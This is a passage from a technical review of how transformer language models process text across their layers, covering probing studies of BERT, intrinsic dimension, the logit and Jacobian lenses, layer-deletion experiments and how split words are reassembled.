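| 1 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 94 | 4 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 95 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 95 | 0 | 0.25 |

The expected layer is (10 + 8 + 3) / 15 = 1.4, but the centre of gravity is 2.7. The two differ because most cases are easy and need only layer 1, while a probe that can use every layer relies mostly on layer 3, where the property is easiest to read. The 24-layer version of BERT showed the same gap, with the highest gains in layers 1 to 7 and the weights concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts that work for easy cases.

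They report that both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The 12-layer version of BERT had roughly the same order, at similar relative depths. The order often differed in individual sentences. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers labelled "toronto" as a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified "toronto" as the thing being smoked. In a strict pipeline, an entity's type would not depend on a later step.

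### Why the two measures disagree

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, calculated how well each measure matches the pipeline order. The correlation was 0.933 for the expected layer but only 0.319 for the centre of gravity. With eight tasks, the lower correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44).

Some tasks draw on many layers, which can explain much of this disagreement. The weights for two of the most semantic tasks were close to uniform. Equal weights on the embeddings and 24 layers give any task a centre of gravity of 12, so these two tasks end up near the middle instead of at the top.

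The expected layer has a similar problem. The largest gain came in one of the first four layers in all eight tasks, and in layer 1 in six of them. A task can therefore have a late expected layer only if further gains are spread over many later layers. If the gains were equal in all 24 layers, the expected layer would be 12.5. Niu and colleagues found that the unevenness of the gains matches the pipeline order almost as well as the expected layer does (r = −0.869). They conclude that the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information existing side by side throughout BERT, with the semantic information more evenly spread. They also object to averaging layer numbers, because these give only an order. This objection seems weaker, since each layer is one more step of computation and an average number of steps has a clear meaning.

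The measured order of tasks also depends on the choice of test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings on BERT and then sorted the examples by context length, the number of tokens between the first and last word involved. At every range of lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities. But when all the dependencies spanned nine or more tokens and all the entities three to five, the order reversed. By varying the mix of lengths for each task, they could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks. Some of these mixes were extreme, and most of the 5,040 possible orders could not be produced, so the network does constrain the order.

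Niu and colleagues also re-examined a 2019 study by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah, which had placed surface information in BERT's bottom layers, syntax in the middle and semantics at the top. Across the study's ten tasks, the rank correlation between this order and the best layer for each task was 0.596. It fell to 0.269 without the two surface tasks, sentence length and word content. Niu and colleagues built their own probe, which learns weights for both layers and token positions and can choose different ones for each sentence. Over 20 random seeds and 30 rounds of training, the correlation was 0.503 with all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks.

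BERT therefore seems to separate surface information from the rest, but the evidence that it handles syntax before semantics is weak. In Jawahar and colleagues' results, all three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. *Construction Identification and Disambiguation Using BERT* (2025) found that probes for phrases of the form "noun to noun", such as "face to face", also peaked in this region. The probes were best at rejecting scrambled versions of these phrases at layer 9.

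### Estimating intrinsic dimension

BERT fills in missing words using the text on both sides, while current language models predict the next token from the preceding text alone. Much of the later work on next-token models measures the geometry of whole layers instead of probing them on a list of linguistic tasks. One measure that requires no labels is intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe where a set of activations lies.

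The two-nearest-neighbour estimator needs only the distances between activations. For each activation, the researcher divides the distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest one. If μ is this ratio, then

intrinsic dimension ≈ 1 / (average of ln μ)

This works because the volume of a ball with radius r grows as r^d in d dimensions. If the points around an activation are evenly spread, the probability that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ^(−d), so the average of ln μ is 1/d. On a line the average is 1, so the second neighbour is typically e ≈ 2.7 times as far away. An average of 0.05 gives 20 dimensions, where the second neighbour is typically only 5 per cent farther away, because a ball with a 5 per cent larger radius has about 2.7 times the volume.

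Noise can distort the distances between very close neighbours, and the curvature of the manifold matters over long distances. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, therefore estimated intrinsic dimension with a generalised version of the two-nearest-neighbour estimator. It compares the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours, and the original estimator is the case k = 1. They chose a k around which the estimate was stable, often 32, and halving or doubling k barely changed the results.

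### A peak in dimension

Cheng and colleagues studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions. They took 50,000 passages of 20 tokens from each of three text collections and recorded the activation at the last token of each passage.

The intrinsic dimension of the activations was in the tens at most, far below 4,096. In four of the five models, its main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, the main peak ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models had another peak near the end, usually smaller, though in OLMo it was as high as the main one. A smaller and a larger Pythia model also had the main peak.

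Several tests link this peak to what the models have learned about language. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the tokens in the text, the dimension stayed low in every layer. An untrained Pythia model had no peak, but one developed during training. Passages that were nearest neighbours at the peak were often far apart in the first layer, so the model had stopped grouping passages by the features that dominate its input. The peak layers of the five models also grouped passages in similar ways.

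Probes gave a more direct test. Their accuracy at recovering sentence length fell sharply from about the start of the peak. Their accuracy at detecting two swapped words, an implausible word or clauses in the wrong order nearly reached its maximum during the peak and stayed high afterwards. Linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments showed the same pattern.

The peak covers more than a third of the layers in most of these models, so some changes would fall within it by coincidence. OPT provides the best check because its peak comes much later than in the other models. Its loss of information about sentence length and its rise in accuracy on syntax and meaning also come much later, which makes coincidence less likely, though OPT is only one model.

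Cheng and colleagues also report that models whose peak starts earlier predict text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error (p = 0.01). But the 15 data points come from five models, each tested on three collections of text, so they are not independent and the p-value is too low. The height of the peak was only marginally related to performance. Later work by Antonello and Cheng connects these phases to fMRI recordings.

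The probes kept their accuracy after the dimension had fallen, so the peak does not show that a model needs many dimensions to represent abstract information. In an earlier study, Valeriani and colleagues placed the main semantic information in layers where the dimension dipped between two peaks. Their results for language were preliminary and came from a single model. They looked for semantic information by comparing nearest neighbours instead of training a probe, and they averaged the activations of all tokens, while Cheng and colleagues used only the last token's.

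### From clusters by subject to clusters by answer

Doimo, Serra and colleagues, in *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2024), studied how activations group together. They used 9,181 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, all with the answers A, B, C or D, under three conditions: the question alone, the question after five worked examples (few-shot learning), and the question alone after the model had been trained further on such questions (fine-tuning). At each layer, they used an algorithm to look for regions where the activations at the last token were densely packed.

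The researchers then compared these clusters with the subjects and with the answers, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The table lists the highest match with subjects, which occurred in the early layers, and the approximate match with answers in the later layers.

| Model | Subjects, five examples | Answers, five examples | Answers, fine-tuned |
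|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the match between clusters and subjects stayed below 0.27. With five examples, 75 of the 77 clusters in layer 4 of Llama-3-8B each came almost entirely from one subject, and neighbouring clusters belonged to related fields such as medicine and biology. Halfway through the model, the number of clusters fell from 60–70 to 10–20. The intrinsic dimension peaked around layer 16 and dropped sharply over the next three layers. Fine-tuning mainly changed the second half of the model.

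The early clusters may be weaker evidence about the model than they seem. The worked examples came from a set with only five per subject. If they matched the subject of the question, as is usual with this benchmark, all questions on a subject followed the same five examples, and that shared text alone could group those questions together by layer 4. The later clusters are partly a product of the task, because a model that must output one of four letters has to group questions with the same answer at some point.

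The abrupt change in the middle layers is more informative. It appears in several measurements, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B went through the same change in its clusters but had no peak in dimension, so the absence of a peak does not show that a model lacks stages.

### What the logit lens shows

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. It shows which word a model would predict from each layer, which clusters and dimensions do not reveal. The method needs no training and treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. It multiplies the activation by the unembedding matrix and applies softmax to get a probability for every token.

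Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, whose training text was about 90 per cent English. In one task, the models translated a word between two other languages, for example the French "fleur" into the Chinese "花". The researchers chose Chinese words that were single tokens and had a single-token English translation, so they could compare the probabilities of "花" and "flower" directly.

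In the first half of the layers, neither word had a noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. It then declined, and "花" replaced it in the last few layers. The same order appeared in all three model sizes and when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. When the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, the probabilities of that word and its English translation rose together, but English still came first when the repeated word was German, French or Russian.

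Wendler and colleagues describe three phases, in which the activations lie first in an input space, then in a concept space, and finally in an output space. In the middle layers, the activations lie partly outside the directions that the model uses to choose between tokens. The researchers suggest that these activations represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because most of the training text was English. They do not think the model translates everything into English and then works from the translation. The lens alone can't distinguish the two explanations, because it can describe an activation only as a mixture of tokens.

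The logit lens also fails in early layers. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, and if all were equally likely, the uncertainty would be about 15 bits. In the first half of the layers, the lens's predictions had an uncertainty of about 14 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 16,000 tokens. The model may not yet have computed anything useful, or the information may lie along directions that don't affect the unembedding matrix's output.

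Suppose activations have three numbers, the unembedding vector of "flower" is (1, 0, 0) and that of "stone" is (0, 1, 0). If an early layer represents a flower as (0, 0, 1), both logits are 0 and the lens gives each word a probability of 50 per cent, although a probe would find the flower at that layer. If a later layer then copies the third number into the first, the lens favours "flower" for the first time, which makes it look as if the model has only just represented the flower.

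Something similar happens in Llama-2. In the same three models, Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for places improved steadily through the first half of the layers, where the lens shows almost nothing. The concept phase therefore starts where it does partly because the lens begins to work there.

The tuned lens corrects for such differences with a separate transformation for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues avoided it because it would have learned to turn "flower" into "花" and so hidden the effect they were looking for. The Jacobian lens instead interprets an activation by the words it tends to make the model output later.

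### Why middle layers transfer best

Researchers also compare layers by using their activations for a different task. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that involve classifying, grouping or ranking texts. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which processes text with a running memory instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had found an improvement of at least 2 per cent in three smaller models. Choosing the best layer after seeing the results may explain part of the smallest improvements, but it is unlikely to explain an improvement of 16 per cent.

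A likely reason is that the last layer has a narrower job. It has to turn each activation into a prediction of the next token, and may discard information about the text that this prediction doesn't need. Skean and colleagues add that middle layers have already removed superficial detail from the input. To measure how much a layer compresses a text, they took the matrix of dot products between the activations of all its tokens and computed its eigenvalues. If p_i is the i-th eigenvalue as a share of their total, the entropy is

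S = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Ten activations of equal length at right angles to each other are spread evenly over ten directions, each with a share of 1/10, so their entropy is ln 10 ≈ 2.3. If all ten point the same way, that direction has a share of 1 and the entropy is 0. In models that predict the next token, this entropy fell in the middle layers and rose again in later ones, a pattern Skean and colleagues call a compression valley. The changes were milder in BERT. Image models trained to predict the next part of a picture also had the valley, so the researchers attribute it to the training objective rather than to language.

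This is compatible with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that the dimension rises in the middle layers. The entropy describes how the tokens of one text spread out, while Cheng and colleagues compared the last tokens of thousands of texts. The two measures also respond differently to the lengths of the activations. If one of the ten perpendicular activations becomes 100 times as long as the others, the entropy falls from 2.3 to about 0.01, even though the other nine are unchanged and all ten still point in different directions. A valley in entropy therefore does not by itself show that a layer has discarded information.

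This weakens Skean and colleagues' explanation that middle layers transfer well because they balance useful information against noise. Such a balance is easy to see once the best layer is known. A stronger test would be to predict a new model's best layer from its entropy before running any tasks.

### Where one stage ends and another begins

Many of these profiles are curves without obvious breaks. If a measurement rises in equal steps from 0 to 1 over 32 layers, thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75 divide the model into early, middle and late stages, with boundaries at layers 8 and 24. Changing the thresholds moves the boundaries, and adding a third creates a fourth stage. A curve like this therefore can't determine the number of stages, such as the four that Lad and colleagues describe. Cheng and colleagues also needed a convention for the edges of their peak. They set its end at the nearest inflection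 point after the maximum, and its beginning at the last earlier layer with at least the same dimension as the end.

Better evidence would be a sudden change at the same depth in several unrelated measurements and for many kinds of text. The transition Doimo and colleagues found comes closest, because the dimension, the number of clusters and their separation all change near layer 17 of Llama-3-8B. But they measured it at the last token of multiple-choice questions, and on ordinary text the high-dimensional phase is much broader. The changes also don't all share one boundary, since the perceptual geometry that Singh and Chopra (2026) measured in the same model matched human judgements best in the early-middle layers.

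Averaging over tokens can also hide abrupt changes. If 32 tokens each switched abruptly from one kind of representation to another, but each in a different layer, the average would change smoothly. Niu and colleagues found a difference of this kind between tokens in BERT. Their probe for the depth of a parse tree relied most on prepositions at layer 3.2 on average, and on nouns at layer 7.3. Using only the last token avoids averaging over tokens, but it leaves out all other positions and still averages over texts. In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the last token could also be any word, because the passages stopped after 20 tokens, even mid-sentence.

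A profile also cannot show how the model would behave without a given range of layers. Cheng and colleagues suggest removing layers inside the peak and, separately, layers outside it, then comparing the damage.

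## What happens when layers are deleted, swapped or patched

Lad and colleagues removed layers from language models one at a time and measured how much each removal changed the predictions. They also ran neighbouring layers in reverse order. They first posted the study in 2024, and the 2025 version covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Microsoft's Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The researchers tested them on one million tokens from random passages of the Pile, a public collection of training text.

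### Removing one layer or reversing two

Suppose layer A adds f(x) to a residual stream vector x, and layer B then adds g of whatever it receives. The normal result is

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

Suppose layer A adds f(x) to its input x, and layer B adds g(x) to its input. Deleting A leaves x + g(x), while running B first gives x + g(x) + f(x + g(x)). Deletion removes a contribution and changes the input of every later layer, while a swap keeps both layers and changes only what each receives. For example, if A adds 3 to a number and B doubles it, 2 normally becomes 10. Deleting A gives 4, and swapping the layers gives 7. If B adds 4 instead of doubling, the order makes no difference.

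Lad and colleagues counted how often the altered model still ranked the same token first. They also computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of output probabilities, which registers changes in confidence too. In one common form it is

KL = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the original probability of a token and q its probability in the altered model. If "Rome" falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and "Italy" rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the divergence is 0.09, although "Rome" still comes first.

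Without retraining, the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their original accuracy on the top prediction. This range cannot include the first layer, because deleting it or swapping it with the second ruined every model's predictions by spreading the probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had the same effect in some models, though the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, and swaps did less than deletions. Scores on three standard benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

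One layer is 8 per cent of the smallest GPT-2 model but only 2 per cent of the largest, so the same operation is a milder test of a deeper model. Small losses can also add up. If each deletion preserved 95 per cent of the top predictions and the losses were independent, deleting eight layers would preserve 66 per cent.

Deleting the first layer makes the model fail because every later layer was trained on inputs that had passed through it, so its removal gives them all unfamiliar inputs. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding for this reason. The failure doesn't show which job the first layer does.

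### The four proposed stages

To explain the pattern, Lad and colleagues propose that models process text in four stages, each with its own signature.

| Stage | Proposed job | Main signature |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into words and names | Severe damage from deletion and swapping; attention to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build features of meaning from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards a prediction |
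| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into likely next tokens, using many neurons together | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear; the predicted probabilities narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftover features and unlikely tokens | Neurons that suppress particular tokens appear; MLP outputs grow |

Deleting layers near either end of a model harms its performance more than deleting layers in the middle, but this difference does not show where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins. The evidence for that boundary comes from measurements on unaltered models.

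One analysis compares the activations of every pair of layers using centred kernel alignment, a score for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. In several models, the layers form blocks that are similar by this score. Neighbouring layers are bound to be somewhat similar because each adds to the same residual stream, so the edges of the blocks are the informative parts.

To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues trained a linear probe at each layer to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. "Bank", for example, has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probe did best in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. They infer that the model has computed the meaning but not yet used it to choose a token. But the logit lens can miss information in these layers, so its uncertainty is weak evidence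 that the model has made no progress toward choosing one.

Some of the evidence for prediction ensembling comes from identifying neurons by their weights and counting them. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix gives its direct effect on every token's logit. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens and barely affect the rest, while suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. Across the 16 models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85 per cent of the way through, and suppression neurons outnumber them after that. In the best Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25 per cent are suppression neurons, five to eight times the density in GPT-2.

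The logit lens output approaches the final prediction fastest in the layers where prediction neurons become common. These two measurements are not independent, because both use the unembedding matrix. If many neurons in a layer write along the directions that this matrix reads, the logit lens output will change there almost automatically.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether prediction and suppression neurons work as a group. They selected 32 of these neurons and trained probes on their activations to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model itself. Groups of prediction neurons did better than both. The comparison with the model is uneven, because a probe is trained on labelled examples to give a yes-or-no answer, while the model has to choose among its whole vocabulary. The result shows that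 the neurons contain complementary information, but not that the model combines it as the probes do.

Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are fuzzy and that individual tokens may depart from the average pattern. In the abstract of the conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), they offer a hypothesis for interpreting how computation changes with depth, whereas an earlier abstract had offered a framework.

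### Joining the pieces of a word

Detokenization is the best supported of the four stages, because researchers can test it with particular words. A tokenizer may split "Libertarian" into "Liber" and "tarian", and neither piece has the meaning of the whole word. In these models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the last piece is the first position where the model can combine them all.

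Lad and colleagues found that attention heads in early layers put much of their attention on nearby tokens, and that this share falls with depth. They also gave Pythia 2.8B sequences of 16 tokens in which the last four formed one word. One early head moved information from the word's first three tokens to its last, with the most attention on the first. It did not do this for unrelated tokens.

A head may favour an earlier token because it is close or because the two tokens belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, separated these effects in GPT-2 without running it on any text. The input to GPT-2's first layer is a token vector e plus a position vector p. Apart from a rescaling step, the score that a head gives to an earlier token j when processing token i is

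(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ + b (e_j + p_j)ᵀ

where the matrix W and the vector b combine the head's query and key weights. Multiplying this out gives six terms. One of them, e_i W e_jᵀ, depends only on the identities of the two tokens, so researchers can calculate it for any pair in the vocabulary.

Kamoda and colleagues tested how well each of the layer's 12 heads ranks tokens that form a pair with the current token above tokens that do not. In one head, for example, the highest-scoring earlier token for "tarian" is "Liber". In another, the highest-scoring tokens for "Jackson" are "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael". On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the best three heads scored 0.88, 0.81 and 0.79, while the worst scored 0.29, so only some heads in the layer seem suited to joining words.

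The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens, whatever those tokens are. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to two components of the position vectors, one that acts like a steady penalty for distance and another shaped like a wave.

At least for GPT-2, these results contradict Lad and colleagues' statement that the first layer depends only on the current token. But attention scores show where a head gets its information, not whether later layers use that information to represent a word.

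### Two steps in Llama 2

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested this by activation patching. They took 8,933 English words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer keeps whole and split them artificially. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the activation at the split word's last piece and the activation for the whole word, taken near the end of the model, after layer 30 (counting from zero).

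Canonicity also predicts how often the model's next-token prediction stays the same when a word is split. The prediction matched the one for the whole word 78 per cent of the time among the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity, and 24 per cent of the time among the lowest fifth. Splitting "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced" barely changed the predictions, which included "technology". But after "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if "d" began a new word.

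Busigin and Pinter then paired splits that worked with splits that failed. Some pairs shared their last piece, such as "po-or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err-or" (0.48). Both runs start from the same token at the last position, so any difference there must come from the first piece through attention. Other pairs shared their first piece, such as "fo-lder" (0.94) and "fo-od" (0.51). Attention has nearly the same information to copy in both of these runs, so the difference must come mainly from how the model processes the last piece.

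In each case, they copied one component's output at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, then checked whether the result resembled the successful word. Similarity to that word averaged 0.43 in the unpatched failed runs and 0.95 in the successful runs, so closing 53 per cent of this gap raises it to about 0.71.

| Piece that differs | Patched output | Share of the gap closed |
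|---|---|---|
| First | Attention, Layer 1 | 53% |
| First | MLP, Layer 2 (the best MLP) | 28% |
| Last | Attention, Layer 1 | 1% |
| Last | MLP, Layer 1 | 53% |

Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 1 is the second layer. Its attention heads bring in information about the first piece, and its MLP combines that information with the last piece. In the pairs that shared a first piece, the attention outputs were very similar (cosine similarity 0.95), which explains why patching them had almost no effect.

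To test whether this layer moves information in the same way for any two tokens, Busigin and Pinter repeated the attention patch on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", which require no joining. The patch closed 6.2 per cent of the gap for these pairs, compared with 50.8 per cent for split words on the same adapted measure. This control links the patch's effect to joining the pieces of split words, a link that deleting whole layers cannot establish.

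Three heads account for most of the attention effect. Patching one closed 17 per cent of the gap and patching the other two together closed 7 per cent, but patching all three closed 39 per cent. Their outputs point only slightly towards the whole word's embedding (average cosine similarity 0.053). The heads therefore supply information about the first piece rather than a finished representation of the word.

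Removing the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last position lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. When Busigin and Pinter scaled this output up from zero, canonicity rose smoothly to its normal level, then fell once the output exceeded its normal strength. They conclude that the MLP does not retrieve the word from a lookup table, but scaling a vector after the MLP has produced it cannot show how the MLP produced it. A vector from a lookup table can also give a smooth rise and fall. For example, if the stream is (1, 0), the MLP looks up (0, 1), and the correct word lies at (1, 1), the cosine with the correct word is 0.71 without the looked-up vector, 0.95 at half strength, 1 at full strength, and 0.95 at double strength.

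### Longer words and other models

Splitting words into more pieces delays the process, but not in proportion to the number of pieces. To measure the delay, Busigin and Pinter patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time. The stream contained enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap by Layer 2 for two-piece words and by Layer 6 for six-piece words. The third piece added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one.

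The middle pieces help by passing on information about the first piece. When Busigin and Pinter corrupted the middle positions in a successful run without changing the tokens, canonicity at the last position fell by up to 9 per cent for three-piece words and 21 per cent for five-piece words. Each middle position mattered for only two or three layers, and this window moved about one layer deeper with each successive position. Corrupting all the middle positions of a five-piece word at once did 1.6 times as much damage as the individual effects added together, so the positions can partly compensate for one another.

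In all 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, attention delivered the information and an MLP combined it. The number of layers this took depended on how the models encode word order. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their dot product reflects the distance between them. Models with RoPE reached the 80 per cent mark within 1 to 5 layers, while models that learn one vector for each absolute position took 5 to 10. The one model with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty for distance from the attention scores, fell in between.

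Model size, depth, tokenizer and training text did not separate the fast models from the slow ones. Busigin and Pinter suggest, but have not tested, that a head with direct access to relative distance can find the preceding token in one step, while models with absolute positions must first compute the distance. GPT-2 learns absolute positions, yet Kamoda and colleagues found that its first layer already favours nearby tokens. The two results would be compatible if a general preference for nearby tokens is too imprecise to pick out the one immediately before, which may be the case. Training otherwise identical models with different position encodings would test the explanation more directly.

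The early layers also predict whether a split will succeed. At Layer 2 of Llama2-7B, a single direction ranked a successful split above a failed one 94 per cent of the time for isolated words and 97 per cent for words in natural sentences. Shuffling the labels reduced this to chance. The comparison used only the best and worst fifths of the words, which made the task easier than predicting the outcome for an arbitrary word.

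All these words had a whole-word token that could serve as a reference. The rare words and names that tokenizers split in practice have no such token, so the patching results may not apply to them, although Kamoda and colleagues' analysis includes natural splits such as "Libertarian". A model could also use a split word in a form that differs from the whole-word reference, and canonicity would count this as a failure.

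### One prediction refined by every layer

The main alternative to stages is iterative inference, the hypothesis that each layer moves the activations a little closer to the final prediction. In a simple version, the correct answer is 100, the first guess is 0, and each layer halves the remaining distance. After three layers, the guesses are 50, 75 and 87.5. Deleting any one layer makes the final guess 75, and swapping two layers leaves it at 87.5.

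The middle layers tolerate some swapping, which they would not if every layer needed the finished output of the one before. Lad and colleagues interpret this tolerance as a sign that some of the operations can run in either order, and suggest that the model combines many overlapping paths to the same prediction.

When researchers remove an attention head, later components often make up for some of its direct effect on the prediction. This self-repair varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overcorrects. So if deleting a layer does little damage, the layer may have contributed little, or other layers may have compensated for its absence.

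Lad and colleagues ran each layer in a block of five twice in a row, so that a sequence such as 5-6-7 became 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers in the second half of the model made its predictions more confident, and repeating those around 80 to 90 per cent of the way through also improved benchmark scores. They attribute both effects to additional sharpening.

Iterative inference would also predict that an extra step helps, so this experiment does not favour either hypothesis. Sharpening alone may not explain the better scores, because to correct a wrong answer, the repeated layers must change which token is most likely. Doubling the logits of two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, for example, changes the probabilities to 0.69 and 0.31, but the first token remains the more likely one.

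In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the size of each layer's output with that of the residual stream it is added to, in models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and OLMo 2 families. Layers in the second half contributed much less, and skipping them had less effect on later computation. This is compatible with the growing MLP outputs that Lad and colleagues found near the end, because an output can grow while becoming a smaller part of a faster-growing stream. Small late contributions fit gradual refinement, but the paper also describes a clear transition between the two halves, which a process of equal small steps would not produce.

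Layers can refine one prediction more easily if a vector means the same thing at different depths. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study published that November, tested this for individual MLP neurons by moving their outputs to other layers. The test is possible because a neuron's output vector is fixed (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the token "John" whether it refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

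Swaps do so little harm partly because later layers can still use a contribution in much the same way if it arrives one layer early or late. This also counts against a version of the stage claim in which each stage has its own code. Layers could still do different work. For example, neurons that promote particular tokens could be concentrated in late layers even if their output vectors would have had the same meaning in earlier ones.

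### What "stage" can mean

Of the four proposed stages, detokenization best fits the definition of a stage as a range of layers with a distinct function. Its range is narrow, the same two steps occur in 12 models, and the intervention affects the joining of split words far more than it affects ordinary pairs. These experiments have not shown the same for the other three stages. That would require, for example, an intervention on the proposed feature-engineering layers that impairs the model's ability to distinguish two meanings of "bank" more than its ability to choose a next token from features already present.

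Even detokenization occupies different layers for different tokens, since longer words need more layers and a word with its own token has no pieces to join. At Layer 4, Llama2-7B may therefore have finished assembling one word in a sentence but not another.

A weaker meaning of "stage" requires only that the order of the layers matters. Swapping neighbouring layers is a poor test of this because few swaps cross a boundary between stages. A model with 32 layers has 31 pairs of neighbours, but if it has four stages, at most three of those pairs cross a boundary. If the boundaries are gradual, even those three swaps exchange layers with similar functions. Lad and colleagues' swaps therefore rule out a strict order among most neighbouring layers, but they do not show that the second quarter of a model could run after the third.

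Moving whole blocks would be a stronger test. If layers 9 to 16 build features and layers 17 to 24 turn them into predictions, swapping the two blocks should do much more damage than reversing the layers within each block. If all these layers refine the same prediction in similar ways, the two changes should do about the same damage. Both changes would move layers away from their usual inputs, so the comparison would need a control that swaps equally distant blocks within one proposed stage.

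Existing evidence suggests that the steps of detokenization happen in order. Attention has to bring in the earlier piece of a word before an MLP can combine it with the last piece, and the middle pieces of longer words matter in successive layers.

The remaining signatures mostly show trends in where a kind of activity is concentrated, but a range of layers can have more prediction neurons than another without having a distinct function.

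## The comparison between middle layers and a global workspace

The deletion experiments show that a model can often do without any one of its middle layers, but they don't show what those layers do together. One account compares them to the global workspace, an idea from neuroscience. Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the observation that the brain does most of its work without awareness, in specialised processors that work in parallel on tasks such as recognising faces, parsing sentences or controlling posture. According to the theory, a person becomes conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these processors. The person can then talk about it, reason with it and act on it. The workspace holds very little, so pieces of information compete to enter it. Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre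 Changeux later proposed that neurons with long-distance connections form the workspace. In their version, entry is all or none. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus, activity either dies away or surges and spreads across the cortex, which they call ignition.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, examines whether Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, have a counterpart to a global workspace. The question is whether a small part of what the model represents is available for report and flexible reasoning while the rest is not. This concerns access to information. The paper takes no position on whether a system with such access has any experience, which is a separate and disputed question.

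The researchers started with one property of a workspace, that its contents can be reported. They built a tool that finds directions for words the model might say, then tested whether the same directions had the other properties of a workspace.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, translates an activation into a list of words that it tends to make the model say, now or later. To build it, the researchers run the model on a text and pick a layer ℓ and a token position t. They calculate how a tiny change to each number in the residual stream there would change each number in the final residual stream, both at t and at every later position t′. The table of these rates of change is called a Jacobian. They then average the Jacobians over all positions and over 1,000 texts resembling the model's training data:

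J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over texts, t and t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix, then apply the model's usual rescaling step, the unembedding matrix W_U and softmax:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector of one token, a direction at layer ℓ that makes the model more likely to output that token.

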